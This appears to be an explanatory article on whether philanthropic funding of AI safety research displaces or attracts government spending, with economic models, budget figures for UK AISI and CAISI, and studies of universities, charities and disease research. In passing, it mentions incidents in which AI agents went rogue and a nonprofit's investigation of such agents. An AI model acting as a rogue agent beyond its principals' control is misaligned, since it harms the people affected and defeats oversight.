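# Does philanthropic funding of AI safety research displace government spending or attract it?

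## What crowding out and crowding in mean, and who funds AI safety research

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents, or the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Private philanthropists pay for a large part of it and governments pay for some. When two kinds of funder support the same field, economists ask whether money from one displaces or attracts money from the other. For AI safety, the question is whether a $100 million donation to the field would lead a science ministry or legislature to spend less on it or more.

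When a donor funds AI safety research, officials might conclude that the field has enough money and spend their own elsewhere. They might instead spend more on it, either because they take the gift as a sign that the work is worth funding or because, a few years later, it has produced researchers and results that a public programme can use. The gift might also leave government spending unchanged, because no one who sets the budget was thinking about the donor.

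Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announces $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and Observer describes the grant (as "up to" $160 million) as its biggest for technical AI safety to date. Resolution is led by Geoffrey Irving, who has served as chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025). UK AISI is a government body that tests AI models and funds safety research, and it lists alignment among its research areas. The British government therefore has a budget line that overlaps with Resolution's work, and it could cut that line, raise it or leave it unchanged.

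### The definitions

Crowding out happens when one funder's spending causes another funder to spend less on the same thing, and crowding in happens when it causes the other to spend more. Because both definitions are causal, applying them here requires comparing what the government spent with what it would have spent if the donor had not given.

The public response, written r, puts a number on this. It is the change in government spending on a field that one extra philanthropic dollar causes:

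r = (G − G₀) / D

If D is the donor's gift, G is what the government spends after it, and G₀ is what the government would have spent without it, then r = (G − G₀) / D is the change in government spending per dollar donated. The field gains D × (1 + r) in total. For a gift of $100 million, that is nothing at r = −1, $50 million at r = −0.5, $100 million at r = 0 and $150 million at r = +0.5. At r = −1, crowding out is complete, because government spending falls by the full amount of the gift. Values below −1 are possible if officials withdraw more than the donor gave, though it is hard to think of a reason why they would.

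The difficulty is that nobody observes G₀. In the British case, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for UK AISI in October 2026. Philanthropic money for AI safety had been rising steeply that year, but the timing alone doesn't establish crowding in. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the package with security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the industry association techUK had asked for more AISI money in its Budget submission. If the Treasury would have found the same £120 million with no donors in the field, r is zero. If it would have found £150 million, r is negative even though the budget went up.

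A flat budget is just as hard to interpret. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. CAISI's flat budget is consistent with Congress paying no attention to donors, but also with Congress dropping a planned increase because donors had made it seem unnecessary.

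The amount governments already spend limits how much crowding out can have happened through cuts. Economists call it a corner case when a funder already spends nothing on a field and so cannot cut further. Neither the UK nor the US government is in that position, but both are close to it relative to the donors. UK AISI's regular budget and CAISI's together come to about $99 million a year, while Coefficient's commitments grew by about $650 million between 2025 and 2026. If the two governments had responded by closing both bodies, r for those two budgets would have been about −0.15. A more negative value would have to include increases that the governments would otherwise have made, which do not appear in any accounts.

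Some donors think there is little government spending to displace, at least for now. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* summarises an interview in which Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, argued that building guardrails for AI suits philanthropy because government will not move as fast. On that view, G₀ is low in the near term and a donor's dollar displaces almost nothing. Berger has an obvious interest in the claim. His argument also covers only the near term, and leaves open what governments will do in five years about a field that donors have been paying for.

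### Two directions

The literature uses "crowding out" and "crowding in" for two different effects. One is the effect of private money on public spending, which r measures. The other is the effect of public money on private giving, as when a ministry funds a charity or laboratory and its donors then give less or more. Most economic studies measure the second effect. Their results do not automatically apply to the first, because different people make the decisions. A donor who reads that the state now supports a laboratory can redirect a donation the same day, whereas a legislature works to an annual timetable, answers to voters, and may have no official responsible for tracking what foundations do.

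In practice one announcement can fit either direction. The October 2026 package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, and HM Treasury says that OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in AI model credits, which it presents as "a vote of confidence in the UK’s leadership". Read that way, public money came first and private support followed. The companies might equally have made their offer first and so made the lab easier to approve. The text of the announcement fits both orders of events. (Credits are also not cash, nor are they philanthropy in the usual sense; they are the companies' own product.)

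### Three levels at which to measure the response

The size of r, and even its sign, can depend on how widely one looks.

For a single organisation, the question is whether a laboratory that receives a large gift then loses public grants. Suppose it does, and the agency gives the same money to another AI safety group. Then r is −1 for the first laboratory but zero for the field, since the government spends as much on AI safety as before. Measuring only the field would miss the laboratory's loss, while measuring only the laboratory would wrongly suggest that the government had cut its spending on AI safety.

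The same thing can happen across the whole science budget. A government may respond to a gift by moving $50 million from materials science to AI safety. In that case r is +0.5 for the field but zero for the science budget as a whole. A donor who cares only about AI safety will look at the first figure, while a finance ministry, or a donor who also values materials science, should look at the second.

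The two higher levels differ enormously in scale, which limits what a study can detect. The 2025 to 2026 annual report of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) put the public research and development investment for which it was responsible at £58.5 billion over four years (DSIT, 2026). A gift of $100 million is about half of one per cent of one year's share. In the United States, FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports a fiscal 2026 budget of $8.8 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, down from $9.1 billion. That $300 million fall is an ordinary year-to-year change, and it is three times the size of the gift. No statistical method will find the effect of one donor to AI safety in totals like these. Researchers have to measure it at the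 level of the field or the organisation, or else use evidence from a sector where private money is a much larger share of funding.

Reorganisations also make government budgets harder to compare over time. Computer Weekly reports that the new British government has decided to disband DSIT, which included UK AISI, and set up a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The ministry's budgets before and after 2026 will therefore cover different programmes.

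Which part of the government responds also matters. In the United States, Congress appropriates money to an agency for a stated purpose, and the agency has some discretion over how to spend it. The explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, directs "no less than" $55 million to AI research and measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, and "up to" $10 million of effort through CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST's managers could respond to donors by spending less on CAISI without a new vote, and a study of appropriations alone would not show the cut. NIST's total funding rose by $392 million that year, to $1.85 billion, while CAISI's allocation did not change.

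### What counts as AI safety research

Funding totals for the field vary widely, mostly because people count different things. Nearly everyone counts technical research on alignment, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), and control (how to use a model safely even if it is somewhat misaligned). Most people also count testing models for dangerous abilities, although an agency's test of a product before release is closer to inspection than to research. Only some count policy work, security, or the courses and fellowships that train new researchers, which funders call fieldbuilding.

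Coefficient's headline figure for 2025 is $351 million, which covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, with biosecurity counted separately. The grants it lists publicly in its funds for AI and for global catastrophic risks add up to around $400 million for the same year. Both figures are correct, but they cover different sets of grants. Even the narrower one includes a good deal of work that a science ministry would not call safety research. For example, Coefficient describes a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and is adding programmes on the economics of AI, and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to bring mathematicians into the field.

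Governments apply the label even more loosely. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts more than £415 million for "AI security" in the October package. Of this, £120 million is for UK AISI. The rest is £165 million for the biosecurity initiative, £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. These other items mostly use AI for defence, and hardly anyone in the field would count them as research on making AI itself safe. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million in the same Budget for a National Agentic Security Unit, which is harder to classify. Its subject is AI safety, but its task of investigating and responding to incidents in which AI agents go rogue is closer to emergency response than to research.

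How widely the field is defined affects r as well as the totals. Crowding out means spending less "on the same thing", and if donors pay for alignment theory while the state pays for pre-release testing, it isn't obvious that they are buying the same thing. A wide definition makes them look like rival funders of one field, but under a narrow one their spending may overlap very little.

### Spending in the latest year

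The table gives the most recent annual figure for each of the main donors and for the public bodies whose work is clearly AI safety. Coefficient's figure is its own, while the other donors' figures are rougher estimates based on what each has announced. For example, the running total on the website of Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises other wealthy donors, rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Doubling that increase gives the estimate for the year. Sterling amounts are converted at the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News, which gives £120 million as $161 million.

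| Funder | Latest year | What the money pays for, and how much of it is research |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion in commitments expected in 2026 | Technical research, security and fieldbuilding; mostly research and training |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $350 million in 2026 (estimate) | Grants that it makes or recommends to other donors; research share unclear |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $250 million in 2026 (estimate) | "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and cybersecurity; research in part |
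| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million planned for 2026 | AI safety, possibly with some other causes; research in part |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20 million to $40 million planned for 2026 | Mostly the reduction of extinction risk from AI, including policy work |
| Schmidt Sciences | About $20 million in 2026 (estimate) | Academic research |
| UK AISI, regular budget | £66 million a year ($89 million) | In-house research and model testing, and research grants |
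| UK AISI, October 2026 Budget | A further £120 million ($161 million), years not stated | Testing, research and technical standards |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Model testing and standards, with some research |
| Other AI work at NIST | At least $45 million in fiscal 2026 | Measurement science; research, but only partly on safety |

UK AISI states that it has £66 million per financial year, which is close to what the 2025 Spending Review implies. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports £240 million for the institute, as part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, and Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers 2026-27 to 2029-30. If the institute's share covers the same four years, it averages £60 million a year. The institute also reports more than £15 million in research grants, without tying the sum to a single year. This includes a £5 million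 Challenge Fund, which awards up to £200,000 per project, according to a UK government press release. Most of the budget therefore pays for the institute's own staff and testing, and outside researchers seeking public money in Britain have much less available to them than £66 million suggests.

The $10 million figure for CAISI could soon be out of date. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress asked for full funding of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2027, and a bill to establish CAISI permanently in law provides for $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said the real need is nearer $100 million, according to FedScoop. He offered an amendment for that sum and then withdrew it. In mid-November 2026 the federal government was still running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap that generally holds agencies to the previous year's funding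 level. It was due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

Several large public funders are missing from the table because their published totals cover far more than safety. The NSF's $8.8 billion is for all of its science and education programmes. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk projects, will receive at least £1 billion over four years for all its work, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025). UKRI, the main British research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years and does not single out safety in its announcement. Canada's AI safety institute and the European Commission's AI Office also add to public funding. AI companies' in-house spending on safety is neither public nor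 philanthropic. The Alignment Project is partly public and partly philanthropic. It is a grant programme of over £27 million that UK AISI runs with money from OpenAI, Microsoft and others, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

### The ratio of private to public money

Coefficient's $1 billion is about ten times the combined $99 million of UK AISI's regular budget and CAISI's budget. Adding the other donors in the table brings the private total to roughly $1.75 billion, about eighteen times the same $99 million. That total counts some money twice because some funders pass money through one another.

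Both figures probably overstate the gap. Coefficient reports commitments, many of which cover more than one year. Its commitment of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory that works on control, covers two years, and its Epoch grant covers three. If the average commitment lasts two years, Coefficient's annual flow is closer to $500 million and the ratio falls to five to one. Its figures also do not all seem to be calculated the same way. TNW reports that Coefficient will give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. That leaves around $1 billion for AI, biosecurity and every other cause, which is less than the total Coefficient announces for them. However, in the post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient staff expect about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures, the foundation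 of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and more from other funders.

The public spending figures are no more certain. If UK AISI spent all of the new £120 million in one year, public spending would rise to about $260 million, and a Coefficient flow of $500 million would be only about twice as large. Spread over three years, the £120 million would add about $54 million a year. Estimates of the funding ratio between the two public institutes also differ. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, but £66 million at the October exchange rate is nearly nine times $10 million.

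Even if all of UKRI's AI money and ARIA's minimum budget counted as safety research, which is an absurd assumption, adding them to the regular budgets of UK AISI and CAISI would give about $970 million a year. That is slightly less than Coefficient alone expects to commit in 2026. For the missing programmes to bring public funding level with philanthropic funding on that basis, they would have to include a substantial share of the NSF's budget, or safety research would have to be defined very broadly. The figures support only a rough estimate that the ratio of philanthropic to public funding is somewhere between two to one and eighteen to one.

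## Why a government might spend less when donors spend more

Economists first developed this argument for the opposite case, in which public money displaces private gifts. Suppose a woman gives $300 a year to a homeless shelter, and the government then taxes her an extra $100 and gives it to the shelter. If she cares only about how much the shelter receives and how much she keeps for herself, she will cut her gift to $200. The shelter will still receive $300, and she will keep as much as before.

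Warr showed in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity* (1982) that donors who think this way give exactly a dollar less for every dollar the government transfers. Roberts proved the same result in *A Positive Model of Private Charity and Public Transfers* (1984) by looking at what the donor can afford. The tax and the transfer together leave her with the same choices between her own consumption and the recipient's income, so she has no reason to choose differently. This stops being true once the tax exceeds her original gift. She can't give less than nothing, so a tax of $400 raises the shelter's income to $400.

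Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, analysed a general model in which many contributors each choose the best amount for them to give, given what the others give. A small transfer of wealth from one contributor to another does not change the total, because the second increases their giving by exactly the amount the first cuts theirs. Economists call this the neutrality result. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, list among the paper's surprises that fixed taxes on givers completely crowd out their gifts. According to Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, neutrality holds only among people who already contribute, and only if the transfer doesn't cause any of them to stop.

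Few economists take the result as a literal description of charity. It assumes that people care about their own gifts only because they add to the total, and Bernheim (1986) argued in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* that this assumption has untenable implications. One prediction of the assumption, which Faias and colleagues attribute to the economist James Andreoni, is that only the richest person in a large population contributes. That is wrong for a charity with a million small donors, but much closer to the truth for AI safety, where one couple's foundation supplies a large part of the private money.

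Economists have applied such a model to nations contributing to a military coalition as well as to individuals. If a government also cares about total funding, it should spend less when donors spend more, just as donors give less when the government spends more.

### Heutel's reversal

*Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (Heutel, 2009) analyses how government spending responds to private donations, which earlier models had left out. Each citizen in the model has an income y, gives g to a public good, pays a tax t towards it, and consumes the rest, y − g − t. Total spending on the public good is the sum of everyone's g + t. Citizens care about their own consumption and about that total. The government is benevolent, meaning it sets taxes to maximise a weighted sum of the citizens' welfare.

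Now let one citizen raise her gift by a dollar for reasons outside the model. The government can respond by lowering her tax by a dollar. She consumes what she did before, the public good receives what it did before, and welfare is exactly as high as it was. Could the government do better with some other set of taxes? If so, it could have reached the same better outcome before the gift, by charging her one dollar more than in the new plan. Its original taxes would then not have been the best available, which contradicts the starting point. The best response is therefore to cut public spending by exactly the amount of the gift, so r = −1. (Heutel's own estimates from American charities also have a negative sign, but they are not statistically significant.)

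The proof assumes that a private dollar buys the same thing as a public one and that the government values only the total. The government must know about the gift, set its budget afterwards, and have enough existing spending to cut. It must also already know how good the work is, since Heutel argues that a gift that reveals the work's quality can increase public spending. Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors to a public good have private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one.

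Two of Heutel's other assumptions matter less than they might seem to. The first is that the government can refund the donor through a personal tax cut, which no real tax system would do. But *Crowding Out of Private Donations and Government Grants* (Heutel 2007), an earlier version of the paper, imposed a single tax on everyone, and the offset was still complete when all citizens were alike and gave the same amount. The second is that the government is fair, but the result also holds if officials give extra weight to favoured groups. In Roberts's model, politicians maximise their support among rich and poor. That support depends on how well off people are, regardless of who paid for it, so the same reasoning applies.

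The order of decisions matters more. Heutel finds that when identical citizens and the government decide at the same time, the citizens give nothing and the government pays for everything. A donor who cares only about total funding and expects the government to cut its spending by the full amount of the gift also has no reason to give. The size of recent gifts to AI safety therefore suggests that the donors expect r to be well above −1, although they could be wrong.

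### A government with a fixed budget

A science ministry has a budget to divide, and the donor may be a foreign foundation that pays it no tax. Suppose then that the government has a budget B = 100, of which it spends G on the field, and that donors spend P. The government chooses G to maximise

ln(B − G) + a ln(G + P)

The first term is the value of everything else the government buys, and the second is the value of the field. The number a is the weight that the government puts on the field. The logarithms mean that each extra unit of spending is worth less than the one before. The government raises G until the last unit is worth the same in both uses, which happens when 1/(B − G) = a/(G + P). Rearranging gives

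G = (aB − P) / (1 + a)

unless this is negative, in which case G is zero. With a = 0.25, the results are as follows.

| Donors' money (P) | Public spending (G) | Total for the field | r for the whole gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | n/a |
| 10 | 12 | 22 | −0.8 |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | −0.8 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | −0.4 |

A gift of 10 raises the field's total by only 2, because the government moves 8 to other uses. The government acts as if the gift had gone into its own budget, giving it 110 to allocate. It wants a fifth of that, or 22, to go to the field, and since donors have supplied 10, it adds 12. The offset is incomplete because the gift makes the government slightly richer, whereas in Heutel's model the donor's money was already part of society's resources.

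While G is above zero, r equals −1/(1 + a), which is closest to −1 for fields that make up a small part of the budget. The same reasoning appears in research on federal grants to American states and localities. Payne (2009), in *Does Government Funding Change Behavior?*, cites an estimate by the economists James Hines and Richard Thaler that extra income of this kind should raise spending on the grant's purpose by only about 5 to 10 per cent of its amount. If a ministry treated donations the same way, r would be between −0.90 and −0.95.

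At P = 25 the government reaches the corner case, and further gifts displace no government spending. A gift of 50 has an average r of −0.4, but r is zero for the second 25. The average is useful for judging the whole history of philanthropy in a field, but a donor deciding whether to give now needs the r for the next dollar, which can be very different.

Everything above assumes that *a* stays fixed. If the gift of 10 also convinces officials that the field matters more, *a* rises, and public spending can hold steady or grow. Public spending stays at 20 if *a* rises from 0.25 to 0.375. If *a* rises to 0.5, public spending grows to about 26.7, so *r* is about +0.67.

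The fixed-weight model gives an implausible result for AI safety. Suppose the British and American governments treated Coefficient's money, cautiously estimated at $500 million a year, as equal to their own and still chose to add the $99 million they give UK AISI and CAISI. They would then want total spending of about $600 million. AI safety is such a small part of their budgets that r would be almost −1, so without the donors they would have spent nearly all of that themselves. Yet even the sponsor of the CAISI bill puts the agency's need at only about $100 million. That figure might have been higher without donors, but hardly six times higher. More likely, at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong.

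### Different purchases, public credit and fixed budgets

One weak assumption is that donors and the government fund the same work. Warr (1983) pointed out in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* that his neutrality proof does not extend directly to people who contribute to two or more separate public goods. In the worked example, suppose that only a quarter of the donors' money pays for work the government would otherwise have funded, and that the government places no value on the rest. The gift of 10 then counts as 2.5. Public spending falls from 20 to 18, r is −0.2, and public spending reaches zero, the corner case, only when donors spend 100.

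In AI safety, donor and government spending probably overlap most in grants to outside researchers. UK AISI's Challenge Fund and a foundation can pay the same academics for the same work. If donors fund every good applicant, the institute's managers have a reason to spend the money on something else. The overlap is smaller in model testing. Donors pay nonprofits to test and investigate AI systems, but a minister who wants advice from officials with their own technical knowledge has to employ them.

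Displacement may have happened even if there is no overlap today. Roberts describes how private charities responded when American governments took over poverty relief in the 1930s. In 120 urban areas, measured in 1929 dollars, public relief rose from $33 million in 1929 to $315 million in 1932 and just over $1 billion in 1935. Private relief rose from $10 million to $72 million in 1932, then fell to under $15 million by 1935. The New York Association for Improving the Condition of the Poor, which had given material help since 1843, handed many families over to public departments. It kept operating but moved towards health work and social services that those departments did not yet offer.

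Falling incomes could explain part of the decline in giving. Roberts answers that the same association's spending quadrupled in the depression of 1890 to 1894, when New York's public relief grew by only 15 per cent. Comparing two depressions cannot settle the cause, but the change in the association's work is harder to attribute to falling incomes alone. By 1940 the city was paying for relief and the charity for counselling, so someone who looked only at that year might have concluded that their work had never overlapped.

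This history concerns private funders who withdrew when public money arrived, but a government could likewise withdraw from work that donors fund. If officials chose to focus on testing because foundations already paid for alignment research, r is negative for alignment and perhaps zero for AI safety as a whole. But UK AISI still funds alignment research, so the British government has withdrawn only partly, if at all.

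Officials may also want to run programmes of their own. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, considered donors who get satisfaction from their own gifts as well as from the total, and concluded that public money only partially crowds out their giving. Heutel applies a similar idea to governments in an appendix, suggesting that officials might value their own spending because contractors lobby for public contracts. He finds that government spending can then fall by less than a dollar for each dollar donated. Ministers who want to announce a national achievement have a similar motive.

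A small change to the worked example shows how much this can matter. Let the government put a weight of 0.15 on the field's total and a separate weight of 0.10 on its own contribution:

ln(B − G) + 0.15 ln(G + P) + 0.10 ln(G)

In this version, the government still spends 20 when donors give nothing. When they give 10, it spends about 16 instead of 12, so r is about −0.4. At P = 25, it spends about 13 instead of nothing. Its spending never falls below about 9, however much donors give. This version is closer to what happens in AI safety, where governments keep paying for their own institutes alongside a much larger private effort. However, the weights are invented, and other explanations would fit just as well.

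Public spending can also stay where it is because rules prevent officials from moving it. Payne's review gives little support to the idea that officials leave money in place out of inertia alone. Early studies found that a federal grant raised a state's total spending by much more than theory predicted. Economists named this the flypaper effect, because the money seemed to stick where it landed. Payne reports that later work traces most of the effect to a statistical problem: a natural disaster that damages roads, for example, raises both federal and state spending on them. Where the effect remains, rules that constrain the lower level of government explain it.

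Such rules exist for AI safety. A continuing resolution fixes US agencies' budgets whatever donors do, and UK AISI's settlement appears to run for several years. Both systems also budget by agency, so no one has to set a total for AI safety that donors' money could be added to. These arrangements protect an agency's total budget much better than they protect any one activity within it, since managers can still move money between activities.

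### Crowding out by delay

In the cases so far, the government cuts something it already funds. In a young field, it can instead start funding later, or increase its funding more slowly, than it otherwise would have. Suppose that in the original version of the worked example, the government's concern about the field grows each year, so that a rises from 0.05 to 0.25 over five years, and donors spend 10 every year.

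| Year | Weight on the field (a) | Public spending without donors | Public spending with donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 9.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 13.0 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 20.0 | 12.0 |

The public programme begins in year 3 instead of year 1, and its budget rises every year after that. Over the five years, donors spend 50 and the government spends about 39 less than it otherwise would have, so r is about −0.78. A researcher who saw only the last column would see two years of private money followed by a growing public programme, and could easily mistake this for crowding in.

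The example also shows that donors can displace public money even in the corner case, where the government spends nothing. In year 1, the donors' first 5 units reduce government spending to zero, and only their other 5 displace nothing. The test for displacement is therefore whether the government would have spent anything without the donors.

How long the effect lasts depends on what the money buys. Heutel distinguishes public goods that people value as a flow, which each year's spending provides afresh, from those they value as a stock, which accumulates. He observes that when government grants displace private gifts toward a stock, the displacement should continue into later years. The same should be true when private gifts displace government spending. Testing is mostly a flow, since evaluating this year's model does little to reduce the need to evaluate next year's. Research results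 are closer to a stock. If donors pay for a good method of monitoring AI agents in 2026, a ministry that would have funded the same work in 2029 no longer needs to. Public spending in 2029 would then be lower than it would have been without the gift, but few people would connect the two after three years.

Donor funding for AI safety is plausibly more likely to reduce government spending later than to cause an immediate cut. Public programmes in the field are small and recent, so governments have not yet committed most of the money that donors could displace. Multi-year settlements postpone the effect further. If UK AISI's settlement does run to 2029-30, officials may not consider how much of the field donors already cover until they plan the 2030-31 budget.

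Donors can delay government spending only if governments would otherwise have acted soon, and Alexander Berger's case for philanthropy is that they would not have. If he is right about the next few years, donors are postponing very little. An incident that alarms ministers can also outweigh the effect of donations, because it raises *a* regardless of what donors do. In the example, an increase from 0.25 to 0.375 cancels the whole cut from a gift of 10. Public spending would then look unaffected by donors, even though without them the same incident would have raised it to about 27.

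## Studies of how public budgets respond to private money

Measuring r is difficult because donations and public budgets affect each other. Suppose a state cuts a university's funding by $10 million in a recession, and the university then raises $5 million through an appeal. Donations go up as state funding goes down, although the donations displaced nothing. A boom can hide displacement, because alumni give more and the state collects more tax. Both kinds of funding can then rise even if the legislature gives the university less than it would have without the gifts.

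Economists try to get round this with an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts one funder's spending and affects the other funder only through that spending. There are few convincing instruments and few studies. Studies of American public universities and charities measure r itself, the response of government spending to private gifts. Related research helps fill the gap by examining how medical research funders react when the US government changes its spending, and how poorer countries adjust their health budgets when they receive aid.

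### State funding of public universities

In *Government Free Riding in the Public Provision of Higher Education*, Sav (2012) followed more than 1,000 American public colleges and universities over several years. He estimated that each donated dollar cost an institution 83 cents of state funding. The loss was 71 cents at doctoral research universities, 87 cents at colleges that award master's degrees, and $1.10 at two-year colleges. At that rate, a $100 million gift to a research university leaves it $29 million better off. Displacement at two-year colleges is probably close to complete and the estimate a little too high, since it implies that states take back more than donors give.

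Economists call this free riding by the government, as in the title of an earlier paper, *Does the Government Free Ride?* (Becker and Lindsay, 1994). Sav compares his 83 cents with estimates of 45 cents for the 1960s and $1.07 for the 1980s. Taken at face value, these figures mean that displacement more than doubled and then fell. They could also reflect differences in data and method. *Private Giving Crowding Government Funding in Public Higher Education* (Sav, 2010) gives a reason to suspect this, because it reported very different results just two years earlier.

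| Type of institution | Change in state funding per donated dollar, 2010 study | Change in state funding per donated dollar, 2012 study |
|---|---|---|
| All public institutions | 43 cents lost | 83 cents lost |
| Doctoral universities | 43 cents lost | 71 cents lost |
| Master's-level colleges | 32 to 92 cents gained | 87 cents lost |
| Two-year colleges | 32 to 92 cents gained | $1.10 lost |

The 2010 range covers master's-level and two-year colleges together. For both types, the estimate changed sign between the two studies and moved by at least $1.19. The 2010 study used an instrumental variable, so its results are not just raw correlations. Of the three types of institution, only doctoral universities have negative estimates in both studies, which put r at roughly −0.4 to −0.7 for them. They are also the most similar to the laboratories that AI safety donors support.

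Even that range may overstate donors' effect. Sav found that state funding was significantly lower in 2003–04 and 2006–07 than in 2000–01, and that displacement remained after he adjusted for the business cycle. But that adjustment does not account for cases like the university in the opening example, which raised money because its own budget had been cut.

Estimates for individual institutions also cannot show whether the state saved the money or moved it from a university with generous alumni to a poorer college.

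### Government grants to charities

Heutel found no earlier study that had followed a large set of charities over time to test how donations affect government grants. He used the tax returns of about 29,000 American charities that filed every year from 1998 to 2003. The charities worked in fields such as food, housing, employment and crime prevention. On average, government grants made up 26 per cent of their revenue and direct donations 14 per cent. Heutel compared each charity with itself in other years, which removes the effect of permanent differences between charities, such as the causes they serve.

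He used membership dues as an instrument for donations. On the American tax form, dues are only what members pay for benefits to themselves, such as a newsletter or cheaper admission to events, and anything they pay above the value of those benefits is a donation. Charities with more members tend to collect more dues and more donations, but officials awarding grants have no reason to consider how many members a charity has. So if grants fall when dues are high, the extra donations are probably the cause.

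This reasoning may not hold, because a charity that is gaining members may also be better run or better known than before, and may win more public grants for that reason. If so, the estimates would understate displacement.

In five of Heutel's six main analyses, each dollar of donations reduced government grants by an estimated 30 cents to $1.90, but chance could easily have produced any of these results. The sixth analysis, which left out observations in the top 5 per cent for donations or for grants, gave a positive estimate that passed only a weak test of statistical significance. When Heutel split the charities into six fields, three estimates were positive and three were negative. The only statistically significant one was for crime and legal charities, whose government grants rose with their donations.

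In the published version of the paper, Heutel concluded that there was no evidence that donations affect government grants. Donations could still have an effect, since a study this imprecise could easily fail to detect a true r of −0.5. Heutel also cites work by the economists Thomas Garrett and Russell Rhine, who used national totals and found signs that donations displaced grants for some kinds of charity and some kinds of government funding. Their work adds little because national totals are even more exposed to the problem of common causes.

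Charities usually have to apply for government grants, and a charity that has just received a large gift may not bother. Its public funding would then fall even if no official reacted to the gift. This could easily happen in AI safety, where a laboratory with a multimillion-dollar foundation grant has little reason to apply for the much smaller awards of the UK AISI Challenge Fund. The fund could then support another applicant.

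The tax form also combines gifts from foundations and individuals on one line, so Heutel could not separate them. He thought the distinction might matter, because a gift from a foundation that investigates charities before giving may reveal something about the recipient's quality. Most private money in AI safety comes from funders with professional grantmaking staff, so an average that includes millions of small donations made without investigation may be a poor guide to how officials respond to these funders.

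### Research on neglected diseases

Kyle, Ridley and Zhang (2018), in *Strategic Interaction among Governments in the Provision of a Global Public Good*, studied research funding itself, but they measured the effect of government money rather than private money. They examined how other funders responded when the US government spent more on a disease. Their data covered spending on 15 infectious and parasitic diseases from 2007 to 2014 by 259 government agencies and 139 foundations and other non-governmental funders, across 41 countries. The US government supplied 59 per cent of the total.

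The instrument was the membership of the congressional appropriations committees. Congress sets the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and US spending on these diseases tends to be higher when committee members come from states with more research-intensive universities. Seats on the committees depend largely on seniority and party votes, which are unrelated to the plans of research councils in Europe or Brazil.

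When US spending on a disease rose by 10 per cent, other governments cut theirs by about 3 per cent the following year. Other funders as a whole, including foundations and charities, cut theirs by about 2 per cent. Kyle and colleagues calculate that an extra American dollar therefore raised worldwide spending by 70 to 80 cents, a response of −0.2 to −0.3. This assumes that the US provided about half of worldwide spending. If its share were 59 per cent, the response would be −0.14 to −0.21.

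Without the instrument, the result reversed, and other funders appeared to spend more on a disease when the US did. Kyle and colleagues attribute this to unobserved factors that moved all funders in the same direction, as a promising scientific advance would. Donor and government spending on AI safety have also risen together, and the findings on neglected diseases suggest that this can happen even when one displaces some of the other.

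Funders changed how much they spent on a disease, but they rarely started or stopped funding it because of what the US did. Funders in countries where the disease was common responded most, while those in countries with no cases hardly responded at all. The effect may also have been short-lived, because the response Kyle and colleagues found after two years was smaller than after one and no longer statistically significant.

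Some displacement may have happened before Kyle and colleagues' data begin. Brazil's government spent less on HIV research than on dengue and Chagas disease, although HIV caused a hundred times as much ill health there as the other two. They suggest that Brazil may have been able to concentrate on other diseases because the US was already paying for so much HIV research. A year-by-year comparison would miss this adjustment if it was complete by 2007.

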